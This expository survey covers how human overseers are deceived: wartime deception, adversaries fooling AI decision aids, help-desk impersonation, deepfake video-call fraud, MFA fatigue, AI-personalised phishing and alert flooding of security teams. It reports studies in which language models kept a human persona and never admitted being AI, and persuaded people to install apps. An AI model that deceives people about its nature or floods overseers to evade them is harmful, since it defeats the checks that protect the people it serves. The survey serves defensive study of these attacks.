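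Suspicion can also lead a commander to reject the truth. Early in the Second World War, a German aircraft got lost and made a forced landing near Malines in Belgium, carrying officers with secret plans for attacking Belgium and the Netherlands. The officers tried to burn the papers but failed. The Belgian authorities decided that no one could be so careless with real plans and took them for a deception. Daniel and colleagues cite a survey of ten similar intelligence windfalls, five genuine and five planted. The recipients accepted all five planted ones and dismissed four of the five genuine ones, which is worse than chance. The sample is small and was not random, but the pattern makes some sense, because a deceiver takes care to make a leak look plausible and nobody does that for a real accident.

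The most relevant experiment, the Tularosa study, comes from computer security. Kimberly Ferguson-Walter and colleagues recruited more than 130 professional penetration testers, who are hired to find weaknesses in networks by breaking into them. The testers attacked a test network over two days. The researchers varied whether the network contained decoy systems, which look like real computers but hold nothing of value, and whether they told the testers that deception might be present. Each of the four combinations had its own group.

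In the analysis that Ferguson-Walter and colleagues published in 2021, decoys combined with a warning had the greatest effect on the testers' behaviour, compared with the group that had neither. This suggests that the warning did not protect these skilled people from the decoys' effects. The testers may have known from the warning that some of what they saw might be false, but not which part, which gave them reason to doubt the real computers as well. In Daniel and colleagues' terms, the warning would have added an A-type deception to an M-type one.

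The study is limited as evidence about overseers. The testers were attackers working alone, and a wrong guess lost them little more than time, whereas a commander has a staff and can ask for another reconnaissance flight. The warning was also very general. Telling a commander that one particular agent is unreliable, or that a column of tanks has no heat signature, might work much better, because it gives the commander something to check. The study does count against the idea that experienced people only need a reminder to be careful.

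### Decoys and drones in Ukraine

The war in Ukraine has made false evidence cheap and plentiful. In December 2024, before an attack near the village of Lyptsi, Ukrainian drones dropped loudspeakers behind the Russian lines. The loudspeakers played recordings of Ukrainian voices to make it seem that soldiers were there. Ryan and Singer, who made several research visits to Ukraine, report that the attack used only robotic ground vehicles and drones.

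They also report that Russia sends dozens of decoy drones into Ukraine almost every night to overwhelm the air defenses and confuse the people deciding what to shoot at. The decoys can work even if the defenders know that some of the drones are decoys, as long as they can't tell which. Suppose 60 armed drones approach a city whose defenders have 70 interceptors, and every interceptor hits. The defenders can shoot down all 60. If the attacker adds 40 decoys that look the same and the defenders fire at random, they hit 70 of the 100 drones, of which about 42 are armed, and about 18 armed drones get through.

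Even a poor decoy can use up an interceptor. Under the threshold rule, defenders should fire at a drone that is probably harmless if letting an armed one through would be bad enough. The decoys therefore exploit a correct decision, and better judgement would help less than better sensors or cheaper interceptors. Each decoy also takes up attention, because somebody has to assess another track on the screen in the minutes available.

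Drone numbers are likely to keep rising. Ukraine built several thousand drones in 2022, and Ryan and Singer estimate that it had the capacity to build around two million in 2025. Beyond some point, a human crew cannot look at every object, so software has to do the initial sorting.

Real forces have become much harder to hide. Commercial satellites photograph most of the Earth's surface for anyone who will pay, and drones monitor the front line. Toroi (2024), of Romania's "Carol I" National Defence University, concludes that armies should therefore concentrate on hiding their intentions. A commander may count the enemy's tanks accurately and still not know whether they are there to attack or to draw attention from somewhere else. In 1941, Germany could not hide its forces on the Soviet border, so it gave a false reason for their presence.

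### Whether AI exposes deception or invites it

Armies are developing AI that combines reports from many sensors into one picture, picks out unusual activity and predicts what the enemy will do. People disagree about whether such systems will make commanders harder to deceive.

R. V. Jones, a British scientist who worked on wartime intelligence, observed that deception gets harder as the target gains more channels for checking information. If a deceiver has an even chance of fooling each of five independent sensors, the chance of fooling all five is about 3%. No human staff can compare everything that modern sensors collect, but software can, and it may detect that an armoured division on the satellite images is producing hardly any radio traffic. Ryan and Singer accept this argument and think AI will be essential for countering deception, but they add that an enemy will attack it for that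 reason.

Jones also observed that the more channels a deceiver controls, the more convincing the deception becomes, because the false reports confirm one another. It therefore matters whether the sensors remain independent after software has combined them. The Army uses the term *filter* for any point along a conduit that combines or slants information on its way to the commander. A system that merges every source into one picture is such a filter, and a commander who sees only that picture has one channel, however many sensors feed it.

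In 2020, Jacob Simpson argued in The Forge, an Australian Defence Department publication, that an AI system that advises commanders could be easier to exploit than a human if the adversary knows how it works. According to Simpson, these systems look for departures from a pattern of normal activity, so an adversary who learns what the system treats as normal knows what it will overlook. Simpson also argues that designers have to train the system partly on simulations, which contain their own beliefs about the enemy, because there is little data on wars that have not happened. Each stage of the system also relies on the one before it, so an error in interpreting the sensors carries through to the prediction and the recommended response.

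Simpson is right that a fixed program responds to the same input in the same way, and that an adversary could practise against a copy, which is impossible with a human commander. But the adversary would have to obtain a copy or something close to it, and armies guard these systems closely and can change them. Simpson also assumed that software would not understand the context of what it observes. That was a fair assumption in 2020, before large language models came into wide use, but it is weaker now. The essay describes no experiment in which anyone deceived such a system.

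*Automating the OODA loop in the age of intelligent machines* (2022) argues that armies will need human judgement more as they automate, because machine-learning systems make worse predictions when data are sparse, biased or deliberately falsified, as they are in war. (The OODA loop is the military strategist John Boyd's model of decision-making: observe, orient, decide, act.) The paper is right about the data, but its conclusion follows only if human commanders do better under those conditions, and the cases above give little support for that. Stalin, for example, had dozens of accurate warnings in 1941 and explained them away.

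### When the commander and the AI disagree

Suppose a commander expects an attack in the north, but the AI reports normal activity there and flags a build-up in the south. The commander could see this same report in two different situations. In one, the enemy has been reinforcing the commander's expectation, following Magruder's principle, and the software has detected a real build-up that the commander was not looking for. In the other, the enemy has kept its northern preparations within what the software classifies as normal and staged the southern build-up for the software to detect.

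No simple policy solves this problem for the commander. If the commander always follows the AI, the enemy needs to fool only the AI, and automation bias already pushes commanders in that direction. Always overruling the AI means losing its help when the commander's preconception is wrong. Waiting for more information or dividing the reserve between north and south is often sensible, but an A-type deception is designed to cause such delay and dispersal.

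Agreement between the commander and the software is also less reassuring if the designers trained the system on the staff's own assessments, because both may be making the same mistake. If the German high command had built such a system in early 1944 from its own intelligence estimates, it would very likely have predicted an Allied landing at Calais.

The commander can usefully ask which observations each conclusion rests on and whether the enemy could have supplied them. If the warning about the south depends on radio traffic alone, which is fairly easy to fake, it deserves less weight than one that also rests on a captured supply depot. This check only works if the system can show its sources separately and the commander has time to examine them. Otherwise, the commander has to weigh the consequences of each possible mistake, and keeping the reserve where it can still reach either front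 may be better than committing it to the front where an attack seems more likely.

Deception may also affect a commander's later decisions. Simpson suggests that a single successful deception might permanently damage an enemy's trust in its AI, making commanders second-guess it and react more slowly. Whether the damage would be permanent is a guess, and in simulations by Fan and colleagues, trust recovered after a few good results. But in a war, the next important decision may come before trust has recovered, and a commander who lost a battle by trusting the AI could then lose another by ignoring its correct advice.

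## Impersonation and social engineering

*Social engineering* means using a false identity or pretext to get a person to provide access, money or information. The *pretext* is the story that makes the request look legitimate. The target receives a direct request, whereas a deceived commander has to interpret the enemy's signals. *Phishing* is social engineering by email or other written message, *spear phishing* is phishing tailored to one recipient, and *vishing* is social engineering by telephone.

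Attackers target people with the authority to grant their requests, which usually resemble routine ones. A help-desk agent resets passwords and a finance employee makes payments, so the attacker doesn't have to persuade either of them to do anything unusual. Impersonation removes much of the remaining need for persuasion, since few employees ask a finance director to justify an ordinary payment.

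Help desk agents also seem to have a personal incentive not to refuse callers. Suppose turning away a genuine caller wastes $50 of work, and resetting a password for an impostor leads to a $5 million loss. By the threshold rule, the help desk should refuse, or at least check further, once the odds that the caller is an impostor reach 1 to 100,000. But an agent who refuses faces an angry colleague at once, while the employer bears most of the loss from a break-in that will probably never happen. An agent who considers only the consequences for themselves will demand far too much evidence of impersonation before refusing.

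Suspicion does not reliably protect people in a live conversation, which leaves little time to think. *Can You Tell It's AI?* (Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which people went along with scam calls despite saying they were suspicious.

In *Engineered Persuasion*, Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2026) studied what makes a pretext convincing. They asked 180 working adults in the US to describe their jobs and name a coworker and a shared project. The language model GPT-4o then wrote simulated phishing emails at four levels of detail, from the workplace alone up to the coworker and the project. Each extra level raised the average rating by 2.4 points on a 100-point scale and the odds that a participant would choose to open the link by 28%, which roughly doubles the odds over three steps. Participants said that details matching their role and routine made an email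 credible, while a wrong or vague detail, or a request through an unusual channel, made it suspicious. Because they knew the emails were fake, their answers are better evidence of what people find plausible than of what they would do when busy with real email.

### False identity and false evidence

Many frauds, such as romance-baiting scams, combine a false identity with false evidence about the world. For *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) interviewed 145 insiders of the criminal organizations that run these scams, many of them trafficking victims forced to do the work. The scammer spends weeks or months posing as an affectionate friend or partner, then introduces the victim to an investment website that displays invented profits. The website often lets victims withdraw real money at first, so a cautious victim's test withdrawal succeeds. Checking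 the friend's identity would expose the fraud much sooner.

### Calls to the help desk

Help-desk staff can undo much of a company's login security with one decision, because they reset passwords and register new phones for employees who have lost theirs. The FBI and CISA's *Scattered Spider* (2023), an advisory issued with agencies in Canada, Australia and the UK, describes a criminal group that targets large companies and their contracted help desks. Its members had posed as IT staff to deceive employees. A July 2025 update adds that they also posed as employees and persuaded the help desk to reset a password or move the account's second login check to a device they controlled. They gathered personal details from social media and leaked databases beforehand, so they could often answer the questions meant to verify an employee's identity.

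The best-documented case is the 2023 break-in at Clorox, the US maker of cleaning products. The overseer was a help-desk agent at Cognizant, an outside contractor, who had to decide whether to reset an employee's password. According to The Record, Clorox alleges in its lawsuit that agents had to use a verification tool or, if it was unavailable, ask for the manager's name and the account's username. According to call transcripts in the lawsuit, the agents did neither. In one call, quoted in a Reuters story in Carrier Management (2025), the caller says they have no password and cannot connect, and the agent offers to provide one.

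Clorox is suing Cognizant for $380 million. In March 2026 a California judge dismissed a claim of intentional misrepresentation but allowed most of the case to continue (Atkins, 2026, *Cognizant Must Face Clorox's $380M Suit Over Login Sharing*). Cognizant says that Clorox hired it only for limited help-desk work and that it did this work reasonably. No court has yet decided who was at fault, though the transcripts are fairly specific evidence that the check did not happen. The fallback check was weak in any case, because a stranger can often find out who someone's manager is.

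Intruders entered the systems of the British retailer Marks & Spencer on 17 April 2025, and the company noticed two days later. Its chairman, Archie Norman, told a parliamentary committee that the intruders had used "sophisticated impersonation" of a third-party user (Insurance Journal, 2025). The company could not take online orders for more than six weeks. It estimated that it lost about £300 million in profits and hoped to recover up to half of that, according to TheIndustry.fashion's *M&S cyber attackers may have worked with Asia-based DragonForce, MPs hear* (2025). Norman's phrase does not identify who granted the access or which check would have stopped it.

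The two companies describe their attackers very differently. In its lawsuit, quoted in Insurance Journal's *Lawsuit Says Clorox Hackers Got Passwords Simply by Asking* (2025), Clorox says that Cognizant "was not duped by any elaborate ploy". Both descriptions suit the companies that gave them, since Clorox wants its contractor to look careless and a retailer that has to explain a large loss to Parliament wants its attackers to look skilled.

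### The Hong Kong video call

In early 2024 a finance worker at the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering and design firm, received a message that appeared to come from the UK office and asked for a secret transaction. He suspected phishing, but put his doubts aside after joining a video call with people who looked and sounded like the chief financial officer and other colleagues. Police said the colleagues were all deepfakes, meaning fabricated video and voices, according to a CNN report carried by KTVZ. Police put the loss at HK$200 million, or about $26 million, in 15 transfers, according to Hong Kong Free Press (2024).

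The worker was the overseer, deciding whether to send the money. His first judgement was correct, but the people he suspected changed his mind with false evidence for a false identity. They controlled all the apparent colleagues on the call, who seemed like independent sources. R. V. Jones described wartime deceptions in which the deceivers likewise controlled all the apparently independent sources.

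The worker did not make an out-of-band check before paying, such as calling the chief financial officer on a number he already had. The demand for secrecy discouraged such a check. Fortune (2024) reports that he discovered the fraud when he later checked with the company. He could have done so before any of the 15 transfers.

### Repeated login requests

Many companies protect accounts with a second step, in which the employee's phone asks whether to approve a login, so the employee oversees access to their own account. In September 2022, someone who had probably bought an Uber contractor's password on the dark web kept trying to log in. Each attempt sent the contractor another request, which wore down their attention. The approval step kept the attacker out at first, but according to Uber's *Security update* (2022), the contractor eventually accepted a request. InfoQ (2022) adds that the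 attacker also posed as Uber's IT staff, which gave the contractor a reason to think the requests were legitimate.

The approval step did not require the contractor to show that they had started the login. The attacker then reached several internal systems and downloaded staff messages, as well as information from an invoice management tool. Uber found no sign that the attacker had reached customers' accounts or payment details, and it gave no figure for the loss.

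Repetition helps the attacker even if the target is careful. Someone who correctly rejects 98% of false requests has only about a 36% chance of rejecting 50 in a row. This assumes the requests are independent, which is doubtful. A tired person may become more likely to accept, while an alert one may realize after the fifth request that something is wrong and report it. The false message from IT makes the target less likely to notice and report the attack.

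### What AI makes cheaper

An attacker with a telephone and some stolen personal details can carry out the help-desk and repeated-login attacks without AI. AI mainly reduces the skill and time they require.

Personalized phishing emails and cloned voices now cost little to produce. Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, built a program that searched the web for a person's email address, summarized what it found and wrote an email tailored to that person. It produced 4,010 emails for about $120, or three cents each. Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025), in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, cloned voices with a commercial service that costs as little as $5 a month.

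Long conversations are the most labour-intensive part of romance baiting. Gressel and colleagues found that 87% of the roughly 300 staff at one scam operation in Myanmar worked on finding victims and gaining their trust by text message. Language models can do that work, and asking whether they are an AI may not expose them. When Gressel and colleagues instructed three leading models to keep up a human persona and then asked them directly, none ever disclosed that it was an AI.

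### Emails written by AI and by people

In one of the earliest experiments, *Devising and Detecting Phishing* (2023), human-designed emails drew more clicks than those from the language model GPT-4. Czybik and colleagues' review gives the highest click rates as 79% for the human-designed emails and 44% for GPT-4's, among 112 participants. Two papers from 2026 report newer comparisons.

| Type of email | Clicked: Heiding and colleagues, 101 people | Clicked: Czybik and colleagues, 7,741 people |
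|---|---|---|
| Generic, written by people | 12% | 4.1% |
| Generic, written by AI | – | 3.7% |
| Written by human experts | 54% | 24.2% (personalized) |
| Personalized by AI | 54% | 10.0% |
| Personalized by AI with human help | 56% | – |

In *Evaluating large language models' ability to automate spear phishing*, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2026) recruited volunteers around universities and told them to expect targeted marketing emails. Their program, which mainly used GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, researched each person and wrote the message. AI and human experts did equally well, but with only about 25 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a real difference of 20 percentage points. People who have signed up for marketing emails are also more likely to click on them.

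Czybik and colleagues sent their emails to the staff of a German university during its regular phishing training. The human expert, a senior researcher who spent seven minutes on each of 100 emails, got clicks at more than twice the AI's rate of 10%. The expert's rate is based on 24 clicks, so it could plausibly be anywhere from about 17% to 34%, but even the low end is well above the AI's rate. The AI program used small models that run on a single graphics card. A briefing a week earlier had warned staff about phishing, which probably lowered all the rates. The university also let the emails past its spam filter, which could have raised the rates, but the effect may be small because the filter flagged only one of 3,949 emails when the researchers tested it.

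Czybik and colleagues conclude that AI personalization almost triples the click rate of generic phishing. This is probably too high, because the personalized emails went only to staff with information about them online, while most of the generic ones went to staff without any. Staff with online information clicked on generic emails more often than other staff did, at average rates of roughly 7% for the AI-written version and 5% for the human-written one. Within this group, personalization raised the click rate by a factor of about 1.5 to 2. This estimate is rough, because only about 300 people in the group received each generic version.

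More information about the target did not produce better emails. The AI's emails had a click rate of over 12% for people with little or a moderate amount of material online, but 6.3% for those with the most, hardly better than a generic email. Czybik and colleagues found that their models paraphrased long profiles and drifted away from the concrete facts. Additional details did help in the survey by Francia and colleagues, but the participants had supplied them themselves and the model had only a few to use. A model that handles long profiles better might close this gap.

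### Fabricated voices and video

Barrington and colleagues made AI copies of 220 people's voices and played them to 604 listeners in two experiments. In the first, listeners heard two clips and judged whether the same person was speaking. They said yes about 80% of the time when one clip was real and the other was its AI copy, but only about 11% of the time when the clips came from different people with similar voices. In the second experiment, listeners judged whether a single clip was real or AI-generated, and they correctly identified 61% of the copies and 67% of the real voices.

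The listeners in *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* did not know the speakers, and the paper cautions that a clone may be less convincing to someone who knows the original voice well, such as a partner or close friend. Familiarity offers some protection to a finance worker who talks to the director every day, but none to a help-desk agent who has never spoken to the employee being impersonated. An attacker who calls that agent may not need to copy a voice at all.

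Bhatti and colleagues played 22 people the opening seconds of scam calls, half spoken by AI and half by people reading the same scripts. The listeners labelled only 37.5% correctly, worse than guessing, though they were often fairly confident. The experiment used just two AI voices and two human ones, so the result may reflect those four voices more than AI speech in general. All the calls were scams, so the experiment also didn't test whether listeners could tell a scam from a legitimate call, which an overseer needs to do because even a caller correctly recognized as human may not be an employee.

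People do somewhat better with video. In *Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together* (2026), participants recognized 72% of deepfake videos and 79% of real ones, and were equally confident about both. *You Can't Spot a Deepfake?* (2026) is closer to the overseer's task because its 24 participants judged whether a speaker was the person named. They were right 81% of the time but accepted more than a quarter of the fakes. These participants had been asked to judge videos, so they may have been more alert to fakes than someone attending a meeting, as the worker in Hong Kong was.

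Brief practice may not help people much in identifying AI voices. *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech* reports that training changed listeners' brain responses to these voices but did not make listeners any better at identifying them.

### More successful, or only cheaper?

AI-personalized emails succeed more often than the mass emails they are likely to replace. There is less evidence that AI outperforms skilled people, since it matched experts in one email experiment and did clearly worse than them in the other.

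AI may do better in long conversations. Gressel and colleagues had 22 people, mostly from a university, exchange messages with two partners for a week. The participants believed both were human, but one was an AI system built mainly on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. At the end, each partner asked the participant to install a harmless app, and 46% (about ten people) did so for the AI, compared with 18% (about four) for the human. The two partners recommended different apps, a productivity tool and a puzzle game, which could explain part of the gap. The human partners were also not professional scammers. The evidence that participants trusted the AI more is stronger, because they rated it higher on several scales and sent it at least 70% of their messages. Some praised it as a good listener. Unlike a human scammer, an AI system can give each victim that much attention while running dozens of conversations.

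All these experiments used models from early 2025 or before. The small models that Czybik and colleagues used were weak even then, and ChatGPT produced better profiles in an informal trial. The human expert's lead in that study may therefore no longer exist.

The real cases cannot settle whether AI makes these attacks more likely to succeed, because companies rarely publish how many attempts failed. The Hong Kong fraud is the strongest example of AI making an attack succeed, since the worker had recognized the message as fake and changed his mind because of the video.

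Low cost can by itself make a campaign more successful. If the expert's time is worth $60 an hour, each click in the university study cost about $29, compared with about 30 cents for the AI. The expert worked nearly 12 hours and got 24 clicks, while the AI emails got 330. An intruder often needs only one click, so an organization can be much less safe even if each AI-written email is less convincing than an expert's. Cheap personalization also makes more people worth attacking. When a tailored message took an expert's time, attackers had reason to save it for people who controlled large sums or important systems. At three cents a message, they can send one to every employee who can approve a payment or a login.

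## Flooding analysts with alerts

*Alert flooding* means deliberately causing many false or trivial alerts so that analysts miss the real ones or reach them too late. An attacker who floods a security operations center only needs the analysts to run out of time, and doesn't have to make them believe a story, as an impostor phoning a help desk does.

Usually only someone who knows the organization can tell whether an odd login belongs to an intruder or to a colleague on holiday, and most security operations centers (SOCs) have only a few such people. Their attention limits how many alerts the SOC can handle properly.

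### One center's alerts

Companies seldom publish their alert records, so measurements of this problem are rare. *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) uses records from the National Center for Supercomputing Applications at the University of Illinois. The center's nine-member security operations team protects thousands of servers with more than 17,000 active users. One of its monitoring tools raised 115.6 million alerts between 2018 and 2022.

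Until August 2020 the tool raised more than 134,000 alerts a day on average. The center then installed a router that automatically blocks addresses whose behaviour matches well-known attacks, and from December 2020 the average was just under 25,000. The router may not account for the whole drop, because the earlier period included a huge wave of scanning by a botnet, and the center had also improved its rules.

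The router handled 45% of the later alerts by itself, which left about 13,800 a day. If all nine members worked eight hours every day and did nothing else, they would have about 19 seconds for each alert.

Yang and colleagues sorted the 14.4 million alerts from the later period by cause:

| Cause of the alert | Share |
|---|---|
| Successful attack | 0.01% |
| Failed attack | at least 27% |
| Legitimate activity that matched a rule | at least 49% |
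| Unknown | 24% |

The 0.01% amounts to 1,114 alerts, and 1,101 came from a single intrusion. The other two known intrusions in those 19 months raised 13 alerts between them, or about one in every 1.1 million of all alerts.

The noisy intrusion began at 03:42 on 10 November 2021, when someone got into a database server through an account that had no password. The break-in raised no alert, but two minutes later the server began scanning other computers and set off 1,100 alerts in under four hours. The average computer there sets off 0.14 in the same amount of time. An analyst noticed and cut the server off at 07:11. The large number of alerts exposed the intruder because they all pointed to one machine. But four of the 11 known intrusions between 2018 and 2022 raised no relevant alert from this tool, and the center learned of them from users or other sources.

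The center's records, which go back to 2002, also show the effect of limited staff. More attacks began outside working hours than during them, while discoveries peaked between eight and ten in the morning. Yang and colleagues found no evidence that attackers deliberately chose those hours, and time zones could explain the pattern. Most real attacks needed at least two analysts, and the 28 recent investigations with usable dates lasted 53 days on average.

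All of this comes from one research center with an unusually open network. A bank that admits only its own staff might see a very different mix. The figures also leave out alerts from the center's other tools, so the true daily load was higher.

### What analysts call a false positive

For *99% False Positives* (2022), Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic surveyed 20 security practitioners and interviewed 21 from seven SOCs. One lead analyst said that 99% of the team's alarms were false positives, and that the team still had to look at them. Other interviewees said the term covers both *false alarms*, in which the detector reports something that did not happen, and *benign triggers*, in which it correctly reports something that has a legitimate explanation. For example, a detector might flag an outdated version of Java that a company knowingly keeps because an old system needs it. Alahmadi and colleagues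 concluded that most of the supposed 99% were benign triggers. This is consistent with the Illinois figures, in which benign triggers made up at least 49% of alerts.

Some rules are so crude that the distinction is unclear. One SOC had a customer that sold furniture called a drop table, and every sale raised an alarm because "drop table" is also a database command that deletes data. The analysts could not switch the rule off, since a real attack might use the same words.

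A more accurate detector would raise fewer false alarms, but it would not eliminate benign triggers, because those alerts are already correct detections. Only knowledge of the organization helps with them, and even the SOC often lacks it. One interviewee's team investigated a surge of strange traffic before learning that somebody had installed a new security tool without telling them. At Illinois, 2.7 million alerts came from security tests that outside companies ran for the center. The most persistent "attacker", active on 573 days, turned out to be a test scanner that a SOC member had set up without documenting it.

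Incentives add to the load. Analysts who monitor other companies' networks told Alahmadi and colleagues that they feared looking incompetent or incurring fines if they stayed silent, so they reported a great deal as a precaution. Unlike help-desk agents, these analysts have a personal reason to be too suspicious, and their customers must handle the extra reports.

### False alarms on demand

In 2001, Patton, Yurcik and Doss of Illinois State University showed in *An Achilles’ Heel in Signature-Based IDS* that an outsider could set off an intrusion detector's alarms at will. They tested the attack, which they called "squealing", on a detector named Snort. Their program triggered almost all of Snort's rules, producing several hundred kinds of alarm, without carrying out the attacks that the rules describe.

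They listed several uses for this. A burst of false alarms could conceal a real attack, and forged ones could incriminate an innocent party or discredit the detector's records as evidence. An adversary could also, without a burst, trigger one kind of alarm repeatedly until the staff investigated, found nothing and began to ignore it. A real attack that raised the same alarm would then go unnoticed. Germany had used the same approach against British radar operators in 1942.

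The experiment showed only that the detector would raise the alarms. No analysts took part, and Patton and colleagues argued only by analogy with the boy who cried wolf that anyone would miss an attack as a result. They could not say whether anyone was already using the method, but they knew of at least three similar programs, one of which could send 450 imitation attacks within two seconds. They thought a competent administrator would recognize such a burst, and they worried more about false alarms that arrived slowly and looked ordinary.

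Their main remedy was to have detectors check whether a suspicious message belonged to a real exchange between two computers, instead of judging each message alone. This exposes crude forgeries. It is less effective against an adversary whose activity is real but pointless, because the detector is then right to raise the alert.

### How a flood uses up a team's time

Suppose a team can examine 400 alerts a day and receives 300, so it examines them all. An attacker then adds 1,700 fake alerts. The team still examines 400, now out of 2,000, and if it picks them at random, the chance that it examines a given real alert falls from 100% to 20%. Once the total exceeds what the team can handle, the rule is

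> chance of examining an alert = capacity / (ordinary alerts + fake alerts)

The first 100 fake alerts have no effect because the team has time to review them. An attacker needs 500 in total to reduce the chance that the team reviews a given alert to 50%, and 3,700 to reduce it to 10%.

An intrusion that raises several alerts is harder to hide in a flood. If analysts have a 20% chance of examining each alert, they have about a 67% chance of examining at least one when the intrusion raises five, and 89% when it raises ten. Flooding therefore helps intruders most when their own activity raises few alerts.

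Few teams would choose alerts at random. If this team reads the oldest alerts first, it reaches every real alert, but late. It ends the first day with 1,600 unread, so an alert that arrives the next morning waits four days. Because the team can clear only 100 more alerts a day than it receives, the backlog from a one-day flood lasts 16 more days. If the team starts with the most severe alerts, the outcome depends on how the software ranks the fakes. Fakes ranked low have little effect, but 400 ranked above a real alert keep the team from reaching it that day.

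Grouping similar alerts can restore the team's capacity. If software recognizes that the 1,700 fakes are variations on 17 patterns, it can show them as 17 clusters of 100. The team then has 317 items to examine, 83 fewer than it can handle. Ndichu and colleagues describe DeepCASE, a system in which analysts judge clusters of similar event sequences instead of single events. In its published evaluation, which included real company data, DeepCASE cut the analysts' workload by about 90%.

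Grouping alerts works only if the software keeps the real alert out of the fake clusters. If it puts the real alert in with 100 fakes and the analyst opens one as a sample, the chance of seeing the real one is about 1%, compared with 20% without grouping. Ndichu and colleagues note that DeepCASE is in theory vulnerable to an attacker who inserts events.

Grouping alerts can also throw away details that an investigator needs. The monitoring tool at Illinois merges the alerts from one scan into a summary that leaves out which computers the scanner targeted. As a result, Yang and colleagues could identify a target for only 52% of the alerts. They recovered many of the missing targets from connection logs, which the center keeps for two years because the files are large.

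### A model of the overloaded operator

In the example above, the flood changes how many alerts the team examines but not how well it examines them. In the model Huang and Zhu (2021) present in *RADAMS*, it changes both. They call the attack *informational denial of service* and define it as a sequence of real attacks mixed with feints, meant to raise alerts. In their example, a stream of trivial security alerts occupies a nuclear power plant's operators while the attacker slowly changes the reactor's temperature.

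Each attack in the model is either a feint or real, and each has a target. The operator sees neither the type nor the target, only the alert's labels, such as which part of the plant it concerns and how critical it seems. These labels are imperfect clues, because a feint sometimes looks critical and a real attack sometimes does not. The next attack and its timing depend on the current attack but not on earlier ones.

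The operator inspects one alert at a time while others keep arriving. New arrivals raise the operator's stress, and beyond a certain number they make the operator less efficient. The model measures the useful work in an inspection as

> effective inspection time = time spent × average efficiency

An operator who spends enough time on an alert will probably identify it correctly. If the operator turns to a newer alert too soon, the inspection is incomplete. The operator never opens some alerts.

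RADAMS, the proposed defense, is meant to keep new alerts from interrupting the inspection in progress. When the operator starts on an alert, the software makes the next few less noticeable, for instance by showing them in a pale colour and without a sound, but the operator can still open them. In the simulations, the software could tone down zero to three alerts, and it learned by trial and error which number worked best after each combination of labels. Toning down more alerts gives the operator longer to concentrate but raises the chance of overlooking one.

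In the main simulation, new alerts arrived every 6 to 15 seconds on average, and recognizing a real attack took about 15 to 20 seconds. An incomplete or missing inspection cost $300, and identifying a real attack earned $100 or $500 depending on the target. The best policy was to tone down three alerts every time, which reduced the expected cost by about 16% for three of the four combinations of labels and by 20% for the fourth. Three was the most the software could choose, so a larger number might have done better. However, Huang and Zhu prove that beyond some point, toning down each additional alert only adds cost. When they raised the cost of an incomplete inspection, the software toned down fewer alerts after one that looked uncritical, and eventually none.

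RADAMS failed against the heaviest floods. Huang and Zhu gave the attacker a budget of $270 a day, with each real attack costing four cents and each feint 0.4 cents. Once feints made up more than 80% of the attacks, RADAMS did no better than leaving the display alone. At 80%, the budget pays for about 24,000 attacks a day, or one every 3.6 seconds. Toning down three alerts then gives the operator about 14 seconds before the next conspicuous one. That is slightly less than it takes to recognize a real attack, which is probably why RADAMS stops helping. When feints cost half as much as real attacks, the attacker could not afford such a flood and did the most harm with roughly equal numbers of each.

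No people took part, and a real operator's efficiency may not follow the assumed curve. Every alert in the model comes from the attacker, whereas real queues are full of benign triggers. Huang and Zhu varied the frequency of attacks and the share of feints, but they did not test an attacker who changes tactics while the software is learning. The 20% is therefore evidence that interruptions are worth managing, but a poor estimate of what a SOC would gain.

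### Fifty alarms, half of them false or nearly all

For *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (2023), Lucas Layman and William Roden of the University of North Carolina Wilmington recruited 52 volunteers through computing courses, mailing lists and the university's security office, and analysed the results of 51. The volunteers played junior analysts who had to escalate or dismiss each alarm. Each alarm reported that someone had logged in from two cities too far apart for the time between the logins. A playbook listed typical travel times and innocent explanations, such as software that disguises a user's location.

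Each volunteer judged 50 alarms, of which 25 (50%) were false for one group and 43 (86%) for the other. Nobody told the volunteers how reliable the detector was or whether their answers were right.

| Median result | 50% false | 86% false | Significant difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| True alarms that the volunteer escalated | 83% | 86% | No (p = 0.098) |
| Escalated alarms that were true (precision) | 80% | 33% | Yes (p < 0.001) |
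| Time to judge all the alarms | 13.4 minutes | 18.8 minutes | Yes (p < 0.001) |

Most of the fall in precision comes from the shortage of true alarms in the 86% group. Both groups made the right decision on about three quarters of the alarms. If the volunteers in the 86% group had judged each alarm exactly as well as those in the 50% group, their precision would still have fallen to between 30% and 40%, through the same base-rate effect that lowers the precision of detectors. The result is therefore weak evidence that false alarms made anyone's judgement worse, but it is a good reason to want fewer of them, because senior analysts have to deal with whatever the juniors escalate.

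A flood of alerts may reduce the number a team can examine as well as lengthen its queue. Volunteers in the 86% group took 40% longer, perhaps because false alarms take longer to rule out, or because people who had seen few true alarms were slower to learn to recognize them. If every check took 40% longer, the team that could examine 400 alerts a day could examine only about 286, fewer than the 300 it receives without any attack.

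The detection result does not show that false alarms are harmless. Average detection was lower in the 86% group, at 69% against 78%. With seven true alarms per person and about 25 people per group, the experiment could easily have missed a real decline. Layman and Roden contrast their result with an earlier experiment by Sawyer and Hancock, in which people detected fewer malicious emails when 99% were harmless. False alarm rates in real SOCs are often closer to 99% than to 86%.

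The experiment measured what happens when more of the alarms are false. It did not test flooding, because both groups received the same number of alarms and had enough time to judge them all.

### Deliberate floods and ordinary overload

Alerts can overwhelm analysts even when nobody planned it. The surge at Illinois in early 2018 came from a botnet scanning the internet, and the peaks in early 2022 came from scans for a newly discovered software flaw and from the center's own logging systems. People caused much of this traffic on purpose, but apparently to find vulnerable computers rather than to distract the SOC.

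To prove that a flood was deliberate, investigators would need evidence that the intruder caused the extra alerts and did so to occupy the analysts. Yang and colleagues report no such case among the 11 intrusions in the period their alerts cover. Patton and colleagues showed that such a flood is possible, and Huang and Zhu simulated one. People have deliberately overloaded other overseers, as the repeated login requests at Uber and Russia's decoy drones show, but there is much less evidence that they have done it to SOC analysts. The lack of cases is only mildly reassuring, because a successful flood leaves the real alert unread and Yang and colleagues could not explain 24% of the alerts they studied.

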